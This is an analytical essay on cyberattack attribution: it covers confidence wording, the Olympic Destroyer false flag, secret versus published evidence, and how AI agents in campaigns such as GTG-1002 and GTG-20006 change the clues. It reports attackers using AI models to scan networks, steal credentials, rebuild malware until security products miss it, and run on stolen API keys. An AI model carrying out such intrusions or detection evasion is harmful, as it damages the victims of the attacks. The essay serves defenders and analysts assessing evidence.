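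Likelihood is how probable it is that a judgement is true. Confidence also depends on the evidence, but it measures how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality of the sources and the reasoning. For example, someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. To prevent confusion, the standard forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

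Likelihood and confidence are separate but related. The US National Intelligence University says it is nonsensical for an analyst to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement, because near-certainty needs a strong basis.

"High confidence" means that the analysts consider their evidence and reasoning strong. The judgement may still be wrong, and the phrase doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage. ICD 203 doesn't define the boundaries between low, moderate and high confidence, and security firms and AI companies don't have to follow it. Analysts may also use the phrase when outsiders can't see the evidence.

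A stated confidence level may apply to only one step of an attribution. A firm might have high confidence that two attacks belong to the same cluster but much less confidence that a government ordered them, so a reader should check which claim the level applies to.

Many intelligence and police services also grade their information in two parts, using a system often called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability is unknown. A number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. A new informant with an unconfirmed but plausible story might receive F3, while a source with a good record who passes on a doubtful rumour might receive B4.

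Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a source's honesty doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Under ICD 203, US analysts are expected to describe their sources rather than grade them, including how each source got the information, any motive or bias, and the possibility of deception. Public threat reports rarely include either kind of assessment, so readers often have to make their own.

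### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It cut off Wi-Fi, shut down display monitors and took the Olympics website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found clues pointing to several possible attackers.

Talos, Cisco's threat research team, reviewed the clues later that month. Some pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that many researchers link to North Korea. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file with almost the same name as one from an earlier Lazarus bank theft, and it erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as Lazarus malware had done. But both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them.

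Other clues pointed to China. The security firm Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group linked to China. The shared code could have come from Mimikatz, a free tool. Intezer also found a function for creating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in malware from APT10, another group linked to China.

Olympic Destroyer also spread through networks in some of the same ways as NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. Microsoft announced that the malware used an attack method called EternalRomance, then withdrew the statement a couple of days later. The security firm Recorded Future sensibly named no culprit in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*. It thought that so many unrelated similarities might be a deliberate attempt to confuse researchers.

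Kaspersky found what looked like the best clue in a Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools usually add to a program to list the tools used to build it. In one part of Olympic Destroyer, this record exactly matched one from known Lazarus malware and no other file in Kaspersky's collection, according to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* on Securelist, the company's research blog.

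Some Kaspersky researchers doubted the match because Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters, while the password here was "123". North Korea also seemed to have little reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong Un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore compared the record with the program and found that someone had copied the record from Lazarus malware. As Securelist explains in a follow-up, the record listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code from the 2010 version and referred to a Windows file that had not existed when Visual Studio 6 came out.

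The researchers also found another version of the program, apparently built shortly after the attack began, whose record looked genuine. They suspected that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the false one. Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March 2018 in *The Olympic False Flag*.

Kaspersky published the hashes of both files, so other researchers with copies could check the records themselves. Its motives therefore matter little here, though readers might reasonably wonder about them because Kaspersky is a Russian company and many suspected Russia.

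Exposing the forgery did not identify the attacker. Kaspersky traced the attack to a rented server in Argentina, sold by a Bulgarian company. The customer connected through a Norwegian address belonging to a service that hides its users' locations. The customer also had ties to a website registered with a Swedish address, and that website's contact email led to a small network in Kazakhstan. Someone relying on only one of these links could have blamed any of the five countries.

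Kaspersky noted that some of the methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as Fancy Bear, but reached no firm conclusion. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said there was no evidence connecting Fancy Bear to the attack.

In October 2020, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware…* (2020). It accused one officer, Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm, is separate from Fancy Bear, another Russian group, so blaming Fancy Bear would have misidentified the unit even though the country was correct.

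If the charges are correct, the vague similarity to NotPetya was probably a real clue. Kaspersky had given it little weight because the code was different and the methods were public. Those reasons were sound on the evidence at the time, but they did not rule out NotPetya's authors. The near-perfect match to Lazarus was false, so analysts need to consider how easily an attacker could have planted a clue as well as how closely it matches.

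### Who can prove what

Security firms are usually best at collecting traces and grouping attacks. They see many victims' networks and can publish files for others to examine. Almost all the evidence in Rid and Buchanan's study came from company reports. But a firm cannot normally intercept a general's phone calls or force a bank to hand over payment records.

An AI company's logs and its records of who registered or paid for an account may help identify who carried out an attack, but they seldom show who ordered it.

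Intelligence agencies can sometimes link an attack to a government directly, by intercepting messages or recruiting someone inside an organisation. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty. Most states also have political interests, and they usually keep their best evidence secret.

Prosecutors can obtain records through the courts and accuse named people of particular acts, which gives others specific claims to dispute. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American organisations. The indictment described the victims and the stolen data in detail but gave few technical traces, fewer than the security firm Mandiant had published about the same unit 15 months earlier.

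An indictment is an accusation that a US grand jury approves after hearing mainly the prosecutors' side. The grand jury needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A trial would test the evidence, but foreign officers seldom appear in a US court. The charges against the six GRU officers are a detailed and serious claim by the US government, but no court has tested them against a defence.

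### Whether to trust secret evidence

An attribution based on secret evidence may still deserve trust, because the best evidence may have to stay secret. An agency that published its evidence could lose access to a tapped telephone or endanger a human source. Writing about Olympic Destroyer, Cisco Talos noted that organisations with this kind of intelligence might be the least likely to share it. Governments have also gained experience, and Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity has been attributed.

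The Olympic Destroyer case gives this argument some support. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* reports that in February 2018, while researchers were still publishing contradictory clues, anonymous US officials told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make North Korea look guilty. Kaspersky's finding about two weeks later was consistent with the claim about North Korea.

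The case against relying on unpublished evidence is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes in it. Kaspersky complained that the officials' claims contained nothing that others could verify. Governments may also have reasons to accuse a rival or stay silent about an ally, and even honest analysts can misread evidence that fits what they expect. The US charges in 2020 agreed with the officials' earlier statements, but they were not independent confirmation because they came from the same government.

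Rid and Buchanan accept that some secrecy is necessary but argue that governments should publish more. Details make an accusation more credible, help others defend themselves, and let outside experts improve the analysis, as several companies and research institutes did with Stuxnet. Publication can also produce new evidence. The operators of Careto dismantled their system within an hour of Kaspersky's report, and the speed and skill of such a shutdown can be a clue to who runs an operation. But publishing also warns attackers, who can then avoid the same mistakes.

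A reader can give some weight to an attribution based on secret evidence. It deserves more if the agency making it has often been right in cases where the evidence later came out, if the agency names a particular unit or person, and if it would face consequences for being wrong. Accusations that are vague, come from unnamed officials or are politically convenient deserve less.

When several organizations blame the same state for an attack, their agreement strengthens the attribution only if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose two agencies each name the wrong attacker in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is at most about 1.2%. If the second agency repeats the first one's conclusion, the chance remains 10%. Security firms that examine the same malware are not fully independent either,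 because one planted clue could mislead them all.

The UK government also blamed the GRU for the 2018 attack, in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). According to Computing's *UK accuses Russian GRU military intelligence of conducting malicious cyber campaigns*, the NCSC was "highly confident" of the GRU's role and said the hackers had posed as Chinese and North Korean. It also said a joint operation with US agencies had uncovered the same unit's preparations against the Tokyo Games. If the two countries also shared evidence about the 2018 attack, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from two separate investigations, although British analysts could still have noticed an American mistake.

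Kaspersky's work is more independent, because it was based on the malware itself and the company had no obvious reason to help a case against Russia. The work strongly supports the governments' claim that the attackers tried to frame North Korea. The public still depends mainly on the word of the two governments for the claim that the attackers were GRU officers.

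## Testing an attribution when the attacker used AI

Investigators attribute attacks partly by looking for clues about the people behind them, such as their skill, language, working hours and the tools they build. When an AI model does much of the work, many of those clues reflect the model instead. Some then lose most of their value, but the AI company's logs can provide new ones.

### Skill and scale

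Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that for decades investigators took a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs. They reasoned that few organisations besides governments could assemble enough specialists. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It cited cases in which a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims, and judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

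Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often unskilled attackers now perform like a state. But they weaken the clue, which was useful only while other attackers could rarely match a state's work.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if another is. An analyst starts with the odds before seeing the clue and multiplies:

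new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

AI can make an attacker's skill weaker evidence that a state was responsible, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that a state carried out an attack are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If half of all state operations show a certain level of skill but only a tenth of other operations do, the likelihood ratio is 5, and seeing that skill raises the odds to 5 to 4, or 56%. If AI raises those shares to 60% and 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and seeing the same skill raises the odds only to 1.2 to 4, or 23%.

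Patience, such as spending months reading diplomats' email without asking for money, may also become a weaker clue to who the attacker is, because an AI agent can collect and summarise documents on a schedule at a much lower cost than people can.

### Language, working hours and tools

Attackers could always plant foreign words in their code, but a forger with poor Russian might make mistakes that a native speaker would notice. An AI model can write fluent comments in Russian, Chinese or Spanish on request. Language is also a poor guide to whether an attacker works for a government. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three cyber operations involving Russian speakers. It links one to state espionage, while the other two were financially motivated.

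The language a team uses in private is harder to fake. The security company VMRay recovered a console that a group of attackers used to share notes and playbooks, with separate labels for entries by humans and by AI agents. Its interface was mostly in Russian and included an instruction for operators to write in Russian. A forger would have had to keep up the pretence in a tool meant for colleagues. Even so, the console is only evidence of the operators' language and doesn't show who employed them.

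An attacker's working hours are weaker evidence of location when an AI agent can run all night. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that attackers who use agents are not limited by the time of day or the need for sleep. Commands that reach a victim at 3 a.m. Moscow time are therefore only weak evidence that the operator is not in Moscow.

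Shared frameworks can make unrelated attackers look alike. Anthropic notes that PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduces much of the scaffolding Anthropic first saw in the GTG-1002 campaign. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. According to Otto, Google also found CAIRN and PentAGI in activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

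AI can also make a single attacker look like several. In the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt any file the products detected. Each rebuilt file has a new hash, so analysts who rely on hashes may miss that two attacks belong together. IP addresses can also be unreliable evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the framework behind the six-hour theft of login details changed its IP addresses without an operator. Its traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

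### What provider logs add

An AI company has account records and the prompts, which are often in the operator's own words. The timing of the prompts can also indicate the operator's working hours, because even when an agent runs for 24 hours, its instructions may arrive only when a person is awake. Operators also make mistakes, such as using the same account for an attack and their personal affairs.

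An AI provider can learn details about attackers that a victim's network would rarely contain. Anthropic concluded that the operators of GTG-10007, the group whose agents searched for flaws in security products, spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking role at another, QiAnXin.

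These details help investigators identify the operators, but not a customer. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group's agents did collect military and policy documents that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But all the operators' hands-on intrusions targeted victims in China, which would be unexpected for a foreign espionage team. The operators could have been working for the state, hoping to be hired by it, practising, or stealing for themselves. Evidence of a payment or a list of targets from an official would help distinguish these explanations.

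To continue the invented example, suppose the probability that a state was responsible is 23%, and investigators then find a tasking document from an intelligence service in the logs. If 20% of state operators would leave such a document in their prompts and 1% of other attackers would plant one, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the probability rises to 86%. If 5% of other attackers would plant one, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 55%. Logs can therefore be strong evidence, but how strong depends on how likely other attackers are to plant false clues in them.

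When an attacker uses stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, the activity appears under the key owner's account, so the registration and payment records identify a victim rather than the attacker. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. The prompts are still useful if the AI company can separate the attacker's from the owner's.

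### Three attributions, link by link

The published evidence for GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and exploit_agent supports different steps in attributing an attack to a government. For GTG-20006, Microsoft (2026) also reports on the same method of attack.

| Link | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity belongs together | Anthropic's logs support this | Anthropic's logs support this, and Microsoft's findings support part of it | The files were on one server |
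| It matches a known group | Anthropic gave the group a new name | Microsoft gives reasons for a match with Midnight Blizzard | Google claims no match |
| Who the operators are | Anthropic names nobody | Anthropic gives one operator's online handle and language | Google gives only a language |
| A government was involved | Anthropic asserts that China sponsored the group | The US and UK governments have linked Midnight Blizzard to Russian intelligence | Google names no government |

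### GTG-1002 and the Chinese state

In its full report of November 2025, Anthropic called GTG-1002 "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without giving a reason. The company said it had "high confidence" in this judgement. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the report did not disclose how Anthropic had identified the hackers.

A month later, Logan Graham of Anthropic told the House Committee on Homeland Security in a written statement that the company's high confidence in its attribution came from "technical evidence". Such evidence seldom shows who gave the orders.

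The full report also emphasises that the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. Other statements in the report make this a weaker reason to suspect a state than it once would have been. Anthropic wrote that the framework reached a scale "typically associated with nation-state campaigns" with little human involvement, that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks.

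The operators' apparent aims are better evidence. They had Claude sort stolen data by its value as intelligence, and Anthropic saw signs that they passed lasting access to other teams. An intelligence service might divide its work this way. But criminals also sell access to one another, and neither clue favours China over another country with a large intelligence service.

Anthropic's wording has also varied. Graham's statement describes the group as "sponsored" by, "backed" by and "affiliated" with the Chinese Communist Party, although affiliation can be a much looser connection than sponsorship. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company may have become less certain, or "suspected" may be house style, since the report uses it for state-sponsored groups in general. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its current confidence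 level and saying whether it covers the operators' location, their connection to the state or both.

Official statements have added little evidence. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, its members repeated the company's "high confidence" and cited the company's report as their source. This shows they took the claim seriously, but it is not independent evidence for it. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary written within a day of the report, Mike Bell of the security company Suzu Labs noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, but said that this did not make it wrong and that such confirmation often takes time.

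China rejected the accusation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said on 14 November 2025 that he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Earlier that year, intelligence agencies from several countries had accused China of hacking in a joint advisory. The ministry dismissed that accusation too in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), saying that China opposes hacking and politically motivated disinformation. A government would probably deny a true accusation as readily as a false one, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

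The public evidence makes espionage plausible, but the link to China still depends mainly on Anthropic's word. The most useful new evidence would be a statement from an intelligence agency that reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Anthropic could also publish the attackers' server addresses so other firms could compare them with addresses used by known Chinese groups.

### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

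Anthropic gives more evidence for its attribution of GTG-20006. It says one operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". It also names five pieces of Windows malware, an Android surveillance tool and a set of iPhone exploits, and lists indicators of compromise. Other researchers can search for the malware and the handle, much as a username led a CrowdStrike researcher to a Chinese army building in the Putter Panda case.

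The targets are stronger evidence of a government's involvement than the language is. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Russia's intelligence services would want this material during a war with Ukraine. Some targets fit this explanation less well, including a North African government agency from which the group took more than 300,000 identity records, but an intelligence service may have many interests.

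Anthropic uses the heading "Russian espionage" but makes a weaker claim in the text. There, it calls the operator's methods and targets "consistent with" espionage linked to the Russian state, and its own attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Otto chose "Russian-aligned", a term that can apply without any contact with the government.

Microsoft published its report on the hotel WiFi attacks on 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's. Microsoft attributes the attacks to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, and unlike Anthropic, it explains the link. Storm-2945 resembled another part of Midnight Blizzard in its technical methods, choice of victims, use of messaging apps to deceive people and way of copying email from Microsoft's cloud. Both also used device code phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into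 entering a code on a genuine Microsoft page. Entering the code logs the attacker in to that person's account.

Microsoft could observe attacks on its own customers and examine the malware, which gave it evidence that Anthropic's logs could not provide. It published four domain names, six server addresses and two file hashes, which other firms can use to test whether the incidents are linked.

Anthropic's and Microsoft's descriptions overlap in ways that suggest the same attacker. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found a program that disguised itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Both also describe malware that stops a computer's security software from receiving updates. The names are generic enough that their similarity could be a coincidence, so a file hash that appeared in both companies' evidence would be much better proof.

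However, the reports are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, and Anthropic then cites public reporting to support its own attribution. If Anthropic passed Microsoft a mistaken lead, both companies could have repeated the same error.

**Which Russian service**

Another security firm, ReliaQuest, had described a similar campaign against shared WiFi networks. According to CPO Magazine, that campaign was linked to Fancy Bear, which is associated with Russia's GRU. Midnight Blizzard is associated with a different agency, the foreign intelligence service (SVR). Microsoft acknowledged that the methods resembled an earlier Fancy Bear operation but attributed the campaign to Storm-2945. It also treated ReliaQuest's findings as covering part of the same activity.

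Both attributions point to Russia, so Russian involvement is better supported than the involvement of any particular agency. The disagreement also shows that similar methods can fit two groups. ReliaQuest and Microsoft could narrow the question by comparing the servers and files from the incidents each examined.

The final step in the attribution, from Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, comes from the US and UK governments. Microsoft cites their attribution of the group as a whole, not a finding about the hotel attacks. If Microsoft assigned those attacks to the wrong group, the governments' judgement would not apply to the attacks. A statement from either government about this campaign would therefore strengthen the weakest part of the attribution, as would evidence of who employed the person behind the name JackPoterz.

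### exploit_agent and its Russian comments

Google claimed much less about who ran exploit_agent and named no group or state. Otto reports that one of the Russian comments behind the description "Russian-speaking" was an instruction in a configuration file to enter API keys in that file and not in a chat.

A developer could have written that instruction for a colleague, but it also resembles the advice an AI coding assistant gives its user. Even if a model wrote the comments, they may be informative, because people usually talk to an assistant in a language they know and it tends to answer in the same one. The comments are reasonable evidence that someone involved in writing the code used Russian, unless that person wanted to mislead investigators. They are weaker evidence about the operator, who could have obtained the code from someone else.

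The comments are very weak evidence of a connection to the Russian government. Russian is widely spoken outside Russia, and many Russian-speaking attackers are criminals. The apparent targets, French media, entertainment and education websites, don't establish a connection either. A script on the server removed rival attackers' webshells, which suggests an operator competing for access to poorly protected sites. That seems more typical of crime than of espionage, although a state group might also want to remove its rivals.

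Google was right to go no further than identifying a language. It accused no government, so no government had an accusation to confirm or deny. The companies whose models exploit_agent used could probably add the most evidence. Their records might show who paid for the accounts, which language the operator wrote prompts in and when a person was working. If the keys were stolen, the payment records would lead to the wrong person, but the prompts could still help.

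### Keeping the two questions apart

Evidence about who carried out an attack rarely shows what AI did in it, so a news story can be right about one and wrong about the other. If GTG-1002 turned out to be a criminal gang, the logs would still show Claude scanning networks and testing passwords. If Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work were far too high, any servers that tied the group to China would still be evidence of that tie.

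The two claims may still share a source. Anthropic used its logs to describe what Claude did and probably to support some of its attribution, so misjudging which accounts belonged to the group could weaken both claims. The claims are also connected if an analyst infers from the attack's sophistication that a state was behind it, because finding that the model supplied the skill would then weaken the attribution.

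Attribution also affects estimates of uplift. Experienced intelligence officers could probably have broken into more organisations without AI than novices could, so the same logs would be evidence of less uplift if the operators were intelligence officers.

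## Combining the evidence into one judgement

Ranking evidence in a fixed order, with repeatable tests first, red-team exercises second and case reports last, would give wrong answers because each kind of evidence suits different claims. One victim's log can show that someone used an AI agent to attack a real company, which a thousand successful runs on hacking puzzles cannot, but it cannot show how often the same agent fails. Quality also varies within each kind, so a repeatable test with a faulty grader is worse evidence of capability than a real attack with complete logs.

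### What each kind of evidence can support

The table shows how strongly each kind of evidence can support each of the eight types of claim, assuming the people who produced the evidence worked carefully.

| Claim | Repeatable test | Red-team exercise | Case report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong: others can repeat the runs and count the failures | Strong for whole attacks, but with few runs and often a private target | Moderate: one logged success shows that a task is possible, not how often it works |
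| Existence | None: the evaluator supplies the tools | None: the evaluator supplies the tools | Strong if independent analysts have examined a copy |
| Use | None: there is no real victim | None: the target's owner has agreed to the attack | Strong if the tool's traces appear in a victim's logs |
| Success | Weak: a score only hints at what would happen to a real victim | Weak to moderate, depending on how closely the target resembles the victim | Strong if the victim's records match the attacker's activity |
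| Autonomy | Strong for the test itself: the evaluator has a record of every step | Strong for the exercise itself: the evaluator can log every human instruction | Moderate: logs have gaps and often leave out preparation |
| Uplift | Weak, unless similar people attempt the tasks without AI | Weak: few exercises include a group without AI | Weak: nobody can observe the same attack without AI |
| Novelty | Weak: it covers only the models that evaluators tested | Weak: evaluators try few models on each target | Weak: earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed |
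| Authorship | None: the evaluator is the attacker | None: the evaluator is the attacker | Weak to strong, depending on the links to a person or group |

A repeatable test is therefore the best evidence of capability, and a well-documented case is the best evidence of use. Neither is enough to establish uplift. Anthropic's September 2026 report looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but doesn't compare them with those of attackers working without AI. A randomised trial does make that comparison, but its volunteers may not resemble criminals. The best estimate of uplift would combine a trial, to measure how much AI helps people of a given skill, with cases that show what skills, models and tools real attackers have.

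Different kinds of evidence can also answer different questions about the same tool. Google's discovery of the exploit_agent code shows that the tool exists, and evaluators could learn how often it works by running it a hundred times against test machines.

### Checking whether sources are independent

Several reports that agree are convincing only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and three reports then support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If all three repeat the same evidence, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 50%.

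| Relationship between the reports | Calculation | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two writers partly checked the original report | 1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Two writers repeated the original report | 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Someone who summarises a report without checking it would write the same summary whether the report was right or wrong, so the summary has a likelihood ratio of 1. A summary by someone who checks a few facts adds a little evidence. If that writer repeats 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, for example, the ratio would be 1.5.

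AISI's announcement about the Zero Energy range led to this kind of repetition within days. Zorz, Thesis9 and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, all reported AISI's result. The NCSC responded to it in a blog post, and KBY Technologies summarised that post. Together with AISI's own announcement, that makes six publications but only one measurement. The NCSC's post also gives the agency's opinion of what the result means for companies, which is a separate claim.

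To check whether reports are independent, a reader can ask who saw the original logs, files or test runs. Reports that lead back to the same observer count as one piece of evidence. The reader can then ask whether the remaining observers shared data or staff, or talked to each other before publishing. Shared mistakes also suggest a common source, because two writers seldom make the same odd error separately. For example, an article that gives the speed of the GTG-1002 campaign as "thousands of requests per second" almost certainly relies on the uncorrected version of Anthropic's summary.

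Repetition is harder to notice in a publication that also contains original work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new method for assessing risk, but its introduction repeats Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 as fact, including the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) includes the consultancy's own tests of AI models, which are new evidence of capability, although Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It also describes the GTG-1002 campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI", which adds no new evidence and leaves out the human approvals that Anthropic reported.

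If Anthropic later cited either publication as support for its estimate, it would be citing its own claim. Analysts call this circular reporting. It can happen without dishonesty, because each writer may cite a respectable source and not notice where that source got the information.

Two sources can also each add information without being independent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes two companies' accounts of one incident as "complementary, not independent". Each company could see things the other could not, so the two accounts together are more complete than either alone. But the companies had coordinated their investigation, so a mistake by one could have ended up in both accounts.

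Irregular's tests give better support to AISI's finding. Irregular used different tasks and also found that GPT-6 Astra was very good at attacking simulated networks. A mistake in AISI's range could not have caused Irregular's result. But both evaluators tested the same model, so their agreement is not evidence about other companies' models.

### When tests and cases disagree

In September 2026, the evidence from tests seemed to conflict with the evidence from real cases. AI models had been completing simulated network attacks since April, and software makers were issuing patches at record rates. Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

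Tests and real cases can disagree and both be right, because a test measures what a model can do when the evaluators want it to succeed, while a case shows what attackers did with the models they had. A gap between them has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something investigators could look for.

**Attackers may lack access to the strongest models.** The cyber cases in Anthropic's report, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, so these cases are weak evidence of what attackers could do with a model that strong. If access is the main limit, attacks should become more capable soon after anyone can download a comparable model.

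**Safeguards may be working.** AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. The public version refuses most harmful requests in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. If safeguards explain the gap, AI companies should find in their logs that many attackers gave up after refusals, and some of those attackers should turn up using other models.

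**Attackers may have cheaper methods.** Someone who can buy a working password has little reason to make an agent search for an unknown flaw. If so, we would expect investigators to find attackers using agents mainly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. The NCSC described this pattern in November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using ready-made agent frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

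**Many attacks may go unseen.** *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that investigators often don't examine a break-in closely enough to tell whether AI was involved. If this explains the gap, closer study of seemingly ordinary break-ins should reveal more AI agents. Honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to attract and observe attackers, should also reveal more.

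**The tests may be too easy.** A network with no defenders is a poor model of a company that responds to alarms. If this is the main reason, the same agents should often fail when companies with security teams let evaluators attack their real networks.

The NCSC said in November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This suggests that part of the gap was a delay between what models could do and what attackers did with them. It also fits the explanation about cheaper methods, since the attackers used known weaknesses. But the phrase gives no number, and some of the rise could come from investigators learning to recognise the new frameworks. The statement is not evidence that criminals can now do everything models have done in tests.

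Real attacks using AI can also succeed before models pass related tests. The GTG-1002 attackers entered several organisations in 2025, months before any model completed AISI's test, The Last Ones. The two results are consistent because people had built the attackers' framework and approved the most important steps, while the models in AISI's test worked alone.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

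Some researchers want to combine the evidence in an explicit model, such as a Bayesian network, instead of weighing it informally. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect others and probabilities describe how. When new evidence changes the probability of one variable, the network updates the rest.

Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when AI has pushed cyber risk past a threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Companies often define their current thresholds with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and treat each threshold as a yes-or-no question. A network would give a probability that AI has crossed the threshold. In the researchers' phishing example, the change in the number of AI-enabled attacks depends partly on how available suitable AI tools are and how well defenders detect phishing.

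Test results, threat reports and expert opinion can all inform the same network. One way to include an expert's estimate is to treat it as a small set of imaginary data. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks of some kind would succeed, and gives this estimate the weight of ten attempts. If a test then records 20 successes in 40 attempts, the combined estimate is (3 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 46%. A network can also represent that two news stories depend on one report, which prevents double counting, but only if the person building the network knows about the connection.

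Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built networks for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each estimates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers took the necessary steps of an attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied the probabilities of completing each one to get the attack's probability of success. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two public hacking tests. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

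The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attributed the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might slow attackers down and who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI.

In the small-company scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by no more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ more than tenfold. Disagreements grow quickly because the four factors are multiplied together. If one expert's estimate of each factor is twice another's, their totals differ by a factor of 16.

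Siddik takes a more cautious approach and does not combine the measures at all. The review places three results side by side:

- The two best models wrote working exploits for 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks in a test called ExploitGym.
- Success on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years.
- METR's time horizon for general software tasks doubled about every seven months.

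Siddik treats these results as complementary evidence, not as points on a common scale or an estimate of how likely an attack is. Averaging them would be meaningless because they come from different tasks and use different units. In a Bayesian network, each result instead changes the probability of a particular step. Experts usually judge how much it should change, so the link from test scores to real attacks is often the weakest part of the network.

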